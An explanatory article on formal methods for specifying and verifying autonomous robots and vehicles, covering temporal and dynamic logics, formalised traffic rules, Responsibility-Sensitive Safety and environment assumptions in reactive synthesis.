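An LTL or STL formula describes behaviour and contains nothing about how the car works. To prove that a car will satisfy it, engineers need a separate model of the car. Differential dynamic logic (dL), which André Platzer introduced in 2008, puts the model into the formula. A typical safety specification has the form

Init → [α] Safe

In differential dynamic logic, the formula Init → [α] Safe means that if the system starts in a state that satisfies Init, every possible run of the program α ends in a state that satisfies Safe. The program can contain differential equations, so it can describe the software and the physical motion together.

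The braking calculation for the school bus fits this form. Let x be the car's position, v its speed, b its braking in metres per second every second, and m the point it must not cross. Both v and b are positive at the start:

v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [x′ = v, v′ = −b, while v ≥ 0] x ≤ m

The part in square brackets is the model, in which the position x changes at the rate v and the speed v falls at the rate b until the car stands still. The proof uses the quantity v² + 2bx, which stays constant while the car brakes because v² falls exactly as fast as 2bx rises. The condition on the left ensures that this quantity is at most 2bm at the start, so it stays at most 2bm. Since v² is never negative, 2bx is also at most 2bm, and therefore x ≤ m.

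The condition on the left gives the same braking distance as the earlier calculation. The assumption about the brakes is part of the specification, so a reviewer can see and question it. However, engineers have to rewrite the specification whenever the model changes, for example when they learn that the brakes take time to reach full strength. Luckcuck and colleagues describe a ground robot whose developers used dL in this way to prove safety and liveness properties of its navigation.

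### Claims that compare traces

A single trace is not enough to check the requirement that a robot take the shortest route. If the robot reaches the store room in 14 steps, the trace shows that it arrived and hit nothing on the way, but whether 14 was the fewest possible depends on the other routes it could have taken. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider, working in computer security, called such requirements hyperproperties. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable *sets* of traces, so it can specify how a system's traces must relate to one another.

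Engineers can often work round this. If they know the map, they can calculate that the shortest route takes 14 steps and require the robot to arrive within 14, which is an ordinary property. But that bound applies only to one map and one pair of rooms, and someone must recalculate it whenever a corridor closes. HyperSTL extends STL to hyperproperties, and researchers have used it for security and stability requirements.

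### Describing the system itself

All the formulas so far except the one in dL state what must be true of a system's behaviour. Other formal languages describe the system that produces the behaviour. The simplest description is a state machine, a list of modes with rules for moving between them. A crude one for the school bus example has three modes. The car is *cruising* until the detector reports a school bus, then *slowing*, and then *waiting* if the lights flash. It returns to *cruising* when the lights go out. A model checker can check every path through the machine against an LTL formula. Variants add clocks (timed automata) or probabilities.

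A state machine can also serve as the specification, by accepting some traces and rejecting others. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) points out that such machines can express everything LTL can and more. A standard example is "the beacon is lit at every second step, and may do anything in between". A two-state machine can express this, but no LTL formula whose only proposition is "the beacon is lit" can, because LTL cannot count steps in twos.

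Process algebras suit systems with several parts that run at the same time and exchange messages. They describe each part as a process and define how the processes interact. A planner might wait for a message from the detector while the detector waits for a request from the planner, so both wait forever. Such a deadlock is hard to see in either part alone. RoboChart lets roboticists use a process algebra without writing it themselves. They draw state machines with time budgets and deadlines, and the RoboTool program translates the drawings into the process algebra CSP. It also generates checks for deadlock and a few similar faults. Luckcuck and colleagues say that editing these checks requires some skill in CSP, which many software engineers lack.

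Event-B, a language based on sets, describes a system through variables and the events that may change them. Each event has a condition under which it may occur. In the school bus example, the event "pass the bus" could require the lights to be off. Engineers begin with an abstract model and add detail in stages, proving at each stage that the new model respects the old one. In one project that Luckcuck and colleagues describe, researchers combined Event-B with probabilities to work out how a satellite's on-board system could rearrange itself after faults. Event-B grew out of the older B method. Sogokon and colleagues report a complaint that one of the main obstacles to using methods like B is that the requirements document is often badly written or missing.

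Some researchers describe the decision-making part of a robot as an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true of the world, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing with a plan. One team wrote such an agent to fly a pilotless aircraft, checked its program with a model checker, and then connected the same agent to a flight simulator. The formulas can refer to the agent's beliefs and intentions, so for the school bus, one could check that the agent never intends to pass while it believes the lights are flashing.

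That is easier to prove than the real rule, since the agent's program is small and does not include the cameras, but it is also weaker. If the detector misses the lights, the agent believes they are off and can drive past the bus without violating the formula. In Jackson's terms, the detector is part of the environment again, and the list of assumptions must again include that it works.

### What researchers use

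The 2019 survey by Luckcuck and colleagues counted which formal languages appeared in its 63 papers. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, repeated the exercise with 181 papers published from 2007 to 2024. Both surveys counted languages for describing the system separately from languages for stating the properties it should have:

| Language | System, 2019 | Property, 2019 | System, 2025 | Property, 2025 |
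|---|---|---|---|---|
| State machines and similar | 33 | 0 | 117 | – |
| Temporal logics, including probabilistic ones | 0 | 27 | 4 | 111 |
| Dynamic logics such as dL | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Other logics | 4 | 3 | – | 17 |
| Process algebras | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Set-based languages such as Event-B | 5 | 0 | 4 | 15 |
| Ontologies (formal vocabularies of a subject) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Differential equations | – | – | 12 | – |
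| Other | 5 | 8 | 10 | 17 |

A dash means that the survey had no such category. In both surveys, the most common combination is a state machine for the system and a temporal logic for the properties. Model checkers take this combination as input, and 130 of the 181 papers in the later survey used model checking. *A Summary of Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2019) suggests that model checking may be popular because it is easy to explain to people with no experience of formal methods.

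The growth between the two surveys is hard to interpret because the later one also covers the earlier one's years, but with wider search terms and different databases. Azaiez and colleagues warn that the comparison is not straightforward, and that their searches may have favoured model checking because the search terms named it explicitly. The counts also describe published research, which is a poor guide to what companies do.

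### Ready-made formulas for robots

Short requirements can need long formulas. Sogokon and colleagues quote the rule that, between a call from a floor and the opening of the doors there, a lift may arrive at that floor at most twice. In LTL, this becomes a long nest of "until" operators. Gordon (2025) notes in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic* that even experts make mistakes with fairly simple LTL specifications.

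One remedy is to write the common formulas once and reuse them. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, compiled a catalogue of 22 patterns for mobile robots. They went through 306 papers from four leading robotics journals and conferences, published from 2013 to 2017, and found 245 descriptions of missions in ordinary language. They labelled each with the problem it posed, merged the labels that meant the same, and wrote a template formula for each problem that remained. These are some of the patterns, for places a and b and a condition c:

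| Pattern | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | F a ∧ F b | Go to both places, in any order |
| Sequenced visit | F (a ∧ F b) | Go to b at some point after a |
| Ordered visit | F (a ∧ F b) ∧ (¬b U a) | The same, and do not enter b before a |
| Patrolling | G F a ∧ G F b | Keep returning to both |
| Wait | a U c | Stay at a until c happens |
| Delayed reaction | G (c → F a) | Whenever c happens, go to a at some later point |

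The second and third rows show why a catalogue is useful. Someone who wants a robot to visit the kitchen and then the office might write F (kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, the kitchen and the office again also satisfies this formula. If the robot must not enter the office before the kitchen, the engineer needs the pattern in the third row. The last row has the same form as the first attempt at the school bus rule, so even a correct pattern can be the wrong choice for a particular requirement.

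Menghi and colleagues tested whether the patterns covered real needs. With the companies Bosch and PAL Robotics they devised five missions, such as a supermarket robot that reports missing stock and helps staff put out bottled water. Their software turned the patterns into formulas, an existing planner turned the formulas into plans, and real robots carried them out. They also took 436 requirements in ordinary language from existing robot projects, and two of the researchers independently tried to express each one with the patterns:

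| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Not expressible with the patterns | 66 |
| Ambiguous | 102 |
| Clear to both researchers, who chose the same patterns | 112 |
| Clear to both researchers, who chose different patterns | 156 |

Menghi and colleagues stress that the patterns could express 370 of the 436 requirements. It seems at least as important that the two researchers agreed on how to express only 112 (42%) of the 268 requirements that neither found ambiguous. Some of their different choices may mean the same thing, but both researchers had helped to write the catalogue.

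In a further test, the researchers compared the catalogue with 1,251 formulas that other people had written. Most of the formulas, 1,216, came from one development tool, and only 424 of those matched a pattern or a simple combination of patterns at first. The researchers then added variants of some patterns, counted plain statements about the robot's starting state as matches, and rewrote formulas that referred to the past. After these changes, the catalogue could produce 1,154 of the 1,251 (92%). The result is therefore better evidence that robot missions use a small number of forms than that the original catalogue had captured them.

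The researchers checked the formulas by hand and tested them in 12 randomly generated buildings of 16 locations each. They combined the patterns into ten missions, used a planner to find routes where any existed, and confirmed in a simulator that the routes did what the missions intended. These checks make errors in the templates less likely, but they did not address whether an engineer will pick the right template.

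### What formal languages express badly

The first difficulty for the true-or-false logics is probability. Suppose a car wrongly passes one flashing school bus in 10,000, at random. Its chance of getting through 10,000 encounters without a mistake is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. Over an unlimited run that chance falls to zero, so the car is certain to violate G (flashing → ¬passing) eventually. A car that errs once in a hundred encounters is also certain to violate it, so the formula cannot be used to distinguish the two cars.

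Probabilistic versions of temporal logic can express limits on how likely an event is. In probabilistic CTL, for example, an engineer can require the probability of an illegal pass during the next 1,000 steps to stay below a stated figure. Checking this requires a model with realistic probabilities, including the probability that the detector fails in snow. Robots also observe only part of their surroundings, which adds to the difficulty. Manganaris and colleagues found a few specification methods that handle either randomness or partial observability, but none that handles both.

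Degrees of quality are also awkward to express. Sogokon and colleagues list requirements for a spacecraft, including that it must point in the right direction to within 1 degree "as a threshold" and 0.08 degrees "as an objective". Logic can express both limits, but an error of 0.09 degrees violates a formula that joins them with "and", just as an error of 5 degrees does. The robustness value measures how large the error is, but doesn't capture that the first limit protects the mission while the second is only desirable. A weighted version of STL lets engineers mark some parts of a formula as more important, if they can decide on the weights.

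A formula may also leave out the purpose of the task. Manganaris and colleagues discuss the specification "always periodically return to the charging station", which a robot can satisfy by never leaving the charger. The rule makes sense only if the robot also has a reason to go elsewhere, such as a reward for tidying up.

Formalising a requirement does not make its vague terms precise. According to *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), LTL, STL and a logic for spatial relations called SpaTiaL all build their formulas from basic statements, words such as "and" and "not", and special operators. The precision comes from how these parts are combined. Tumova and colleagues give "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" as an example of an atomic proposition. An engineer can use it to write G *safe-distance*, where G gives "always" a precise meaning but "safe" remains undefined. Someone still has to choose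 the distance in metres, and perhaps a different distance for a child. RELAX, a language for systems that adapt themselves, uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. This allows gradual boundaries, but someone must still decide where they lie.

Other people's intentions are even harder to express. When a bus has broken down and its driver waves the car past, an engineer can add a proposition *waved-on* and permit passing when it is true. But the wave is a permission only if the driver means it as one, and the same movement of the arm might be meant for a child on the pavement. Luckcuck and colleagues describe one project in which a robot used logical statements about a person's beliefs and intentions to predict that person's plan, but it relied on beliefs that the robot and the person both understood. Alternating-time temporal logic can express that two agents are able to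 cooperate to keep the system from ever entering a dangerous state. Such a formula could be true of the car and the bus driver even if the driver has not noticed the car.

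## How are the rules of the road, air and sea turned into conditions a machine can check?

Logic can give "always" an exact meaning, but it does not define many of the words in traffic law. German drivers must not "endanger" the people behind them, British drivers must not "cut in", and ships must act in "ample time". Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, divide the task of making such rules checkable into codification and concretisation. Codification puts the structure of a rule into logic and treats the vague terms as atomic propositions. Concretisation, which they found harder, then replaces each vague term with a measurable condition.

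### One overtaking rule, step by step

Their main example comes from section 5(4) of the Straßenverkehrsordnung (StVO), the German road traffic regulations, which requires that "no following road user shall be endangered" when a driver moves into the left lane to overtake.

The team, which included researchers from a robot-law centre in Würzburg, first consulted legal commentaries and court decisions to find out what the law means by "endangered". Under these, an overtaking driver may make the driver behind slow down, as long as that driver can do so safely. The law sets no fixed following distance, but requires enough for the car behind to stop in time if the car in front brakes unexpectedly hard. The team took "endangered" to mean that the following car lacks this distance.

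The second step was to write the formula:

G (begin-overtaking → sd-rear)

Here *sd-rear* means that the car is a safe distance from the vehicle behind. The formula requires this distance the whole time the car is moving across.

The third step was to define both propositions using positions, speeds and accelerations, which a car can record. The software treats the car as a rectangle. Overtaking begins when the rectangle first touches the line between the lanes, and the first phase ends when the whole rectangle is in the left lane. For the safe distance, the team supposed that the overtaking car brakes as hard as it can. The following car carries on at the same speed for a response time δ and then also brakes as hard as it can. If both can brake at b metres per second every second, the gap must exceed

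v₁δ + v₁² / 2b − v₂² / 2b

where v₁ is the speed of the following car and v₂ that of the overtaking car. The full version has further cases. For example, if the following car has the better brakes, the two might touch while both are still moving.

In the team's test, a simulated car overtook with another car behind it in the left lane. Both started at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) with a gap of about 20 metres, and δ was 1 second. If the overtaking car holds its speed, the last two terms cancel and the required gap is 16.7 metres, so under the rule the car endangers nobody. If δ were 1.6 seconds, which one reply to the British government attributed to the courts, the required gap would be 26.7 metres and the same manoeuvre would break the rule.

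The simulated car did break a different rule, which requires drivers to return to the right lane "as soon as possible" after overtaking. The team had codified this as G (merging ↔ safe-to-return), which requires the car to start returning at the exact moment there is enough room, but the car waited longer. When the team replaced ↔ with →, the car passed. However, the weaker formula only forbids returning too early, so a car that stays in the fast lane forever also satisfies it. Rizaldi and colleagues mention that a logic with time limits could allow a short delay, though someone would have to choose the limit.

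They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their distance checker reports a safe distance exactly when no collision can follow under the stated assumptions about braking. The proof does not establish whether a court would accept their reading of "endangered", and there are two reasons to doubt that it would. First, the regulations forbid endangering the driver behind and "obstructing" the driver being overtaken, but the team used the same condition for both words. Second, the condition seems stricter than the court decisions. If a driver moves in 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at the same speed, and that car gently drops back, the formula counts a violation, although the courts might well find that nobody was in danger.

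### "Do not cut in"

Rule 163 of the British Highway Code, which covers the end of the same manoeuvre, tells drivers to return to the left without delay but not to "cut in". Abeywickrama and colleagues give this as an example of a rule that is hard to make machine-readable. An engineer could borrow the German condition and define cutting in as returning without a safe distance to the overtaken car. That would catch the dangerous cases, but people also call it cutting in when a car pushes into a slow queue, where the safe distance is very short. Learners pick up the meaning from instructors, who spend much of their time on special cases, and the driving test partly checks that everyone has learned the same meaning.

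The method is hard to apply to other parts of the Code for different reasons. *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (2021) derives checkable statements from the overtaking rules and notes that many clauses concern the driver's internal decisions. One example is the advice not to assume that you can simply follow another overtaking vehicle. A recording shows whether a car followed, but not what its driver assumed. In this case, an engineer can instead check whether there is enough room ahead, because the Code gives the advice on the grounds that there may be space for only one vehicle.

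Another clause tells drivers to give cyclists at least as much room as they would give a car. The clause compares the actual drive with a hypothetical one, so a machine cannot check it from a single trace. A minimum distance in metres would be checkable, but it would be a new rule.

Under the Code, drivers should also not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. German courts allow this if the other driver can slow down safely, so a formula written for Germany could be wrong in Britain. Whether the other driver slows down also depends on that driver. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that an engineer has to assume something about what other drivers might do, and that the car may be unsafe whenever the assumption is false.

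### Motorways and junctions

Later work at the Technical University of Munich extended the method from one manoeuvre to sets of rules. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) formalised nine motorway rules in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They drew on the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (a treaty on which many countries base their traffic laws), court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. They first restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it, then wrote it in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators such as "always". For instance, if another car cuts in, the automated car has 3 seconds to restore a safe distance.

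Even so, many terms needed numbers, which the researchers list as "user-defined":

| Term | Condition |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the same lane, each doing 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same, at 30 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster than the lane to the left | Less than 20 km/h faster |
| Impeding the flow of traffic | At least 54 km/h below the highest speed allowed or suggested |
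| Braking abruptly, with nobody ahead | Slowing by more than 2 m/s² |

Maierhofer and colleagues then checked more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from drone recordings of German motorways. Each recording lasted several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.92% |
| Keep to the speed limit | 77.92% |
| Do not brake unnecessarily | 94.93% |
| Do not drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.17% |
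| Do not impede traffic | 99.79% |
| All eight rules checked | 36.56% |

The other three rules, on stopping, on turning or reversing, and on leaving room for emergency vehicles, scored 100% because the relevant situations never arose. The recordings had no slip roads, so the researchers left out the ninth rule, on making room for merging vehicles.

So nearly two thirds of the vehicles broke at least one rule within seconds. The safe-distance figure is surprising because the condition was lenient, assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and brakes almost as good as those of the car in front. For two cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), it required a gap of only about 11 metres. With a reaction time of 1 second, which is closer to a human's, the gap would be 32 metres, and at least as many drivers would have broken the rule. Some of the violations may come from drivers about to overtake, since a car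 approaching at 35 m/s behind one doing 30 m/s needs a gap of 29 metres even with the shorter reaction time.

These results raise the question of whether a car that obeys every rule can fit in with drivers who don't. Maierhofer and colleagues argue that it can, because automated cars react faster and can safely follow more closely. This is a good argument about following distances, but it doesn't apply to speed limits, which 22% of the vehicles exceeded.

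*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) added five rules for junctions, covering stop signs, traffic lights, priority to the right, priority signs and left turns. The researchers again used the StVO, court decisions, commentary and lawyers' advice. To obey a stop sign, a car must stand still within a metre of the line for 3 seconds, a duration the researchers chose. At two recorded German junctions, about 90% of vehicles obeyed this rule. The researchers consider that low, because most of the vehicles had no stop sign to obey. Some drivers rolled through slowly, and others stopped on or just past the line. The paper also reports that 18% of vehicles broke the traffic-light rule, but this was in simulated traffic, so the figure is not evidence about human drivers.

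The junction rules also use the word "endanger", but define it differently. A car endangers another if it makes the other slow down at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres. It also endangers the other if the other reaches the area where their paths cross within 1 second of the first car being there, or if the first car enters that area less than half a second after the other has left. Under the overtaking rule, making another driver slow down was acceptable. The difference may be sensible, since a driver with priority at a junction expects not to have to brake, but engineers therefore cannot define "endanger" once and use that definition throughout the law.

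The junction rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists and signals from police officers, and they assume that the car has a clear view.

### Aircraft, trains and ships

Pilots have rules of a similar kind. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project in which Webster and colleagues formalised parts of the Rules of the Air for a pilotless aircraft. The document runs to some 15,000 words, and formalising all of it was not practical. They chose three rules:

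- If two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each must turn right.
- Near an aerodrome, an aircraft must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise.
- An aircraft must not taxi on an aerodrome's apron or manoeuvring area without permission.

The third rule is almost a formula already, G (taxiing → permission), because permission arrives as a message and a map can mark the areas. The second needs a radius for "near". The first needs limits on the angle between the two courses and a measure of when a collision is likely enough to act on. Webster and colleagues used a model checker to test a model of the aircraft's control system against their formulas. They hoped to show that the aircraft was in some respects equivalent to a human pilot. But three rules are a small part of what a pilot must obey, and the result depends on how closely the model resembles the aircraft.

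Rules written for equipment are easier to formalise. The European Train Control System specification requires that, once an emergency stop has begun, the brake command remain in force until the train is stationary and the driver has acknowledged the stop. Formalising this rule takes little more than the "until" operator and two signals that the system already receives.

The collision rules for ships, known as the COLREGs and agreed internationally in 1972, contain both precise and vague language. A ship counts as overtaking if it comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind the other's beam, the direction at right angles to its side. Software can calculate this from two positions and a heading. Two powered ships meeting on "nearly reciprocal" courses must each turn to starboard if there is a risk of collision, but the rule does not give an angle for "nearly". Action to avoid a collision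 must be taken in "ample time" and show "good seamanship". The COLREGs also allow a ship to depart from them to avoid immediate danger, so any formula that begins with "always" must include this exception and a test for when it applies.

Researchers are now combining the work on roads and at sea. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026), which concerns planning the movements of several vehicles from legal guidelines, draws on the Munich formulas and on earlier research into ships, including a method that simulates possible manoeuvres before choosing one that complies with the COLREGs.

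### Translation by language model

These projects cover so few rules partly because formalising rules is laborious. Programmers have been translating law into logic since at least 1986, when a team published the British Nationality Act as a program in the logic language Prolog. Recently, researchers have tried to automate the translation. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods for automated driving, includes TR2MTL, a 2024 system that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) describes a four-stage method for translating traffic rules from ordinary language into Prolog. *MakSafe* (2026) presents a framework for writing road safety rules formally and checking whether vehicles comply.

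Tools of this sort could greatly reduce the work of codification, but the rules would still need concretisation. A language model can easily produce a faithful translation of the German overtaking rule, such as G (begin-overtaking → ¬endangered), but "endangered" would still need a definition. If the model's output also included a response time of 1 second, that number would be a legal decision that no court or legislator had made, and an engineer might mistake it for part of the law.

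### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye, the driver-assistance company, took a route that doesn't start from any country's traffic code. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, began with the duty of care, the principle in civil law that people must take reasonable care not to harm others. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is an attempt to say exactly what reasonable care means in driving. They wanted a definition that matches human judgement, does not make cars so timid that they block traffic, and lets engineers prove that a car complies. It has five rules:

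1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, you must.

The first rule shows how the model works. Suppose that one car follows another in a single lane. In the worst case, the front car brakes hard, and the rear car speeds up for the whole of its response time before it starts to brake. The smallest safe gap is then

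d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero, if this comes out negative. The symbols mean the following:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 1 s |
| a | Greatest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 2 m/s² |
| b | Least braking that the rear car then applies | 4 m/s² |
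| B | Greatest braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers during its response time, here 20 + 1 = 21 metres. By then it is travelling at 22 m/s and needs another 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car travels 20² / 16 = 25 metres before it stops. The gap must therefore be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

Comparing the stopping points is enough because b is smaller than B. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is always slower, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

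RSS then defines a "proper response". For ρ seconds after the gap falls to the safe minimum, the rear car may do anything except accelerate by more than a. It must then brake by at least b until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The gap was still just sufficient when the danger began, so the rear car can stop without a collision. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes dangerous, which proves that the rear car never hits the one in front, provided that the front car never brakes harder than B or reverses.

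*Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrects a small error in the original RSS derivation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a computer-checked proof, in differential dynamic logic, that RSS is safe and optimal for movement along the lane.

The theorem holds for any values with b smaller than B, and the values determine how the car drives. At 20 m/s, with a still at 2 m/s²:

| Response time ρ | Rear braking b | Front braking B | Safe gap |
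|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 36.3 m |
| 0.3 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 81.5 m |

The third row uses sample values that *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) takes from an earlier study. In the last row, the car treats every vehicle ahead as already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high value of B makes the assumption about the front car more reliable but also makes the rear car hang back so far that traffic cannot flow normally. If the company chooses 8 for B and the front car brakes at 10, the front car stops 5 metres sooner than calculated, and in the worst case the rear car hits it.

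Another limit, Hasuo explains, is that engineers have to write and prove a separate rule for each type of situation, such as following, cutting in or crossing, and the number of situations is enormous. The car may also mismeasure a distance or fail to detect an object, and it can then follow the rule exactly but with wrong data.

There is little evidence on whether people already drive this way. In *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules*, Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019) wrote the rules in signal temporal logic and found few violations in the traffic recordings they selected. By contrast, 37% of vehicles broke the Munich safe-distance rule. The two studies used different traffic and parameters, so comparing their results is weak evidence of which rule is closer to human driving.

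### Freedom from blame

Sogokon and colleagues cite critics who object that RSS is designed to keep the automated car from causing accidents, when it should be designed to avoid them. Mobileye's own *Implementing the RSS Model* says that a car using RSS will never initiate a dangerous situation and so will never cause an accident. Manufacturers have an interest in this definition of safety because it limits what they have to pay for.

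Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that nobody can promise more. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other vehicles, cannot stop one of them from swerving into it. It can rule out such collisions only by staying parked. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), by a separate group, also states that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the car must make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes, and that there would be no accidents if everyone followed the rules. The fifth rule deals with the objection most directly. According to Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, if an object suddenly appears ahead, the car must swerve into the next lane if it can do so without causing a different collision, even if that means breaking rules about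 lane markings.

The reply rebuts the charge that an RSS car may drive into someone else's mistake. It is less convincing on how much care the car must take beforehand, because blame also depends on the parameters. Suppose that another car doing 20 m/s moves in 40 metres ahead. If b is 4, the safe gap is 56.5 metres, so the other driver has made the situation dangerous and a crash would probably count as that driver's fault. If b is 6, the safe gap is 36.3 metres, so the situation is not dangerous and a later rear-end crash would be the automated car's fault. A company could therefore reduce its share of the blame by assuming that its brakes are weak. Its cars would then have to keep longer gaps, which limits the temptation, but blame would still depend on a number the company had chosen.

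Formalised traffic law has the same weakness. *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rizaldi and Althoff, 2015) set out to show that a car which always satisfies the formal rules cannot be held responsible for a collision. *No More Traffic Tickets* (Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues, 2025) still presents compliance partly as a way for operators to avoid liability claims. Both approaches also need a measure of how many crashes happen, regardless of fault.

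### Who may fix the meaning?

Maierhofer and colleagues observe in their junction paper that RSS has no legal basis because it was not derived from national law. Their own formulas have more legal support, since they cite statutes and court decisions for each one. But these sources mostly determine what kind of condition applies, and the researchers supplied many of the numbers. For example, a driver who stops at a stop sign for 2 seconds violates the formula, but a German court might not find a violation.

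Courts have the final say on what the existing words mean, but they decide after the event and on the facts of one case. That is of limited use to an engineer who needs a braking rate before the car goes on sale. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that vague wording lets courts reach a judgement when evidence is missing. They argue that this reason is weaker for automated cars, which record the traffic around them in detail. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that vague wording also lets courts adjust the law as ideas of reasonable care change, a reason that still applies when records are better.

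Regulators can fix the numbers, as Regulation 157 did for cars that cut in on motorways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the RSS parameters too, with different values for human drivers and machines, and for wet or icy roads. A technical standard, IEEE 2846, covers what cars may assume about other road users. Where no authority has made these choices, the manufacturer makes them, and outsiders may not be able to tell what it chose. Althoff and colleagues complain that developers typically leave traffic rules implicit and scattered through a car's software, and want them stated explicitly in one place. A regulator could then at least see which meaning of "endanger" a company had adopted.

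There is a good case for leaving the final choice to a public body, because these numbers affect road capacity as well as safety. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the RSS gap at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,740 cars an hour when b is 6 and about 1,170 when b is 4. Engineers can calculate both figures, but choosing between them means deciding how much congestion people should accept in return for gentler braking.

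## What must be assumed about the world the system works in?

Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. An engineer gives this specification to a synthesiser, a program that builds control software directly from a specification, and the program reports that no software can satisfy it. The specification doesn't rule out moving walls, and if opposite walls slide towards each other, they will hit the robot however it drives. The engineer can remove this problem by adding the assumption that walls cannot move, which nobody would think of telling a human worker.

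### A contract with the environment

A specification is realisable if some controller can satisfy it whatever the environment does. On many traces the walls stay still and the robot hits nothing, but the controller must also succeed on traces where the walls move. The synthesiser treats the problem as a game between the controller and the environment. If the environment can always win, the synthesiser can produce a winning plan for it, called a counter-strategy, such as moving the walls in on the robot from both sides.

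Engineers therefore write the specification as an assume-guarantee contract, here

G ¬wall-moves → G ¬hit

A specification can take the form of a contract that guarantees the system's behaviour under a stated assumption about its environment, such as "if the walls never move, the robot never hits one". Sogokon and colleagues cite Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, who argue that specifications for autonomous vehicles need such a contract because nobody controls the environment or can model it fully.

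Maoz and Ringert (2018), in *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics*, describe a Lego forklift that carries cargo between stations. They began with five requirements in ordinary words, all about the forklift. The finished specification had 12 guarantees and 9 assumptions. One assumption was that a station does not disappear while the forklift is standing at it. An earlier version did not forbid lifting cargo that was already raised, and the forklift destroyed its lifting mechanism.

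A controller can also satisfy its contract by making an assumption fail, because an "if ... then" statement is true whenever its first part is false. Maoz and Ringert considered adding the assumption that the forklift always eventually finds a station. A forklift that stops for good between stations breaks this assumption, so it satisfies its contract without delivering anything. Maoz and Ringert think this may be worse than an unrealisable specification, because the synthesiser produces a controller without reporting a problem. Jackson defines an environment assumption as a statement that holds whatever the machine does. The station assumption does not meet this definition, because whether the forklift finds a station depends partly on what the forklift does.

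Missing assumptions are common. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma'ayan and Maoz followed 20 computer science students who spent a semester writing specifications for simulated robots and traffic lights. Of the versions the students saved, 12% were unrealisable. One team wanted its traffic lights to guarantee that cars would eventually drive on, which was impossible if fog never lifted. The team added the assumption that fog always eventually clears. The specification then failed because roadworks might never end, and after the team added another assumption, it failed again because fog could be followed by roadworks. The fog assumption is true of any real town, but it puts no limit on how long the cars wait. Assuming that fog clears within six hours would give a more useful guarantee, but that assumption would sometimes be false.

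Programs can suggest the missing assumptions. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the counter-strategy to generate candidate assumptions that would rule it out. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes how such methods repeat this step until the specification is realisable, and adds a way to remove redundant assumptions. *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (2014) applies the idea to robots. It treats counter-strategies that leave the robot without a safe move separately from those that trap it in a cycle that never reaches its goal.

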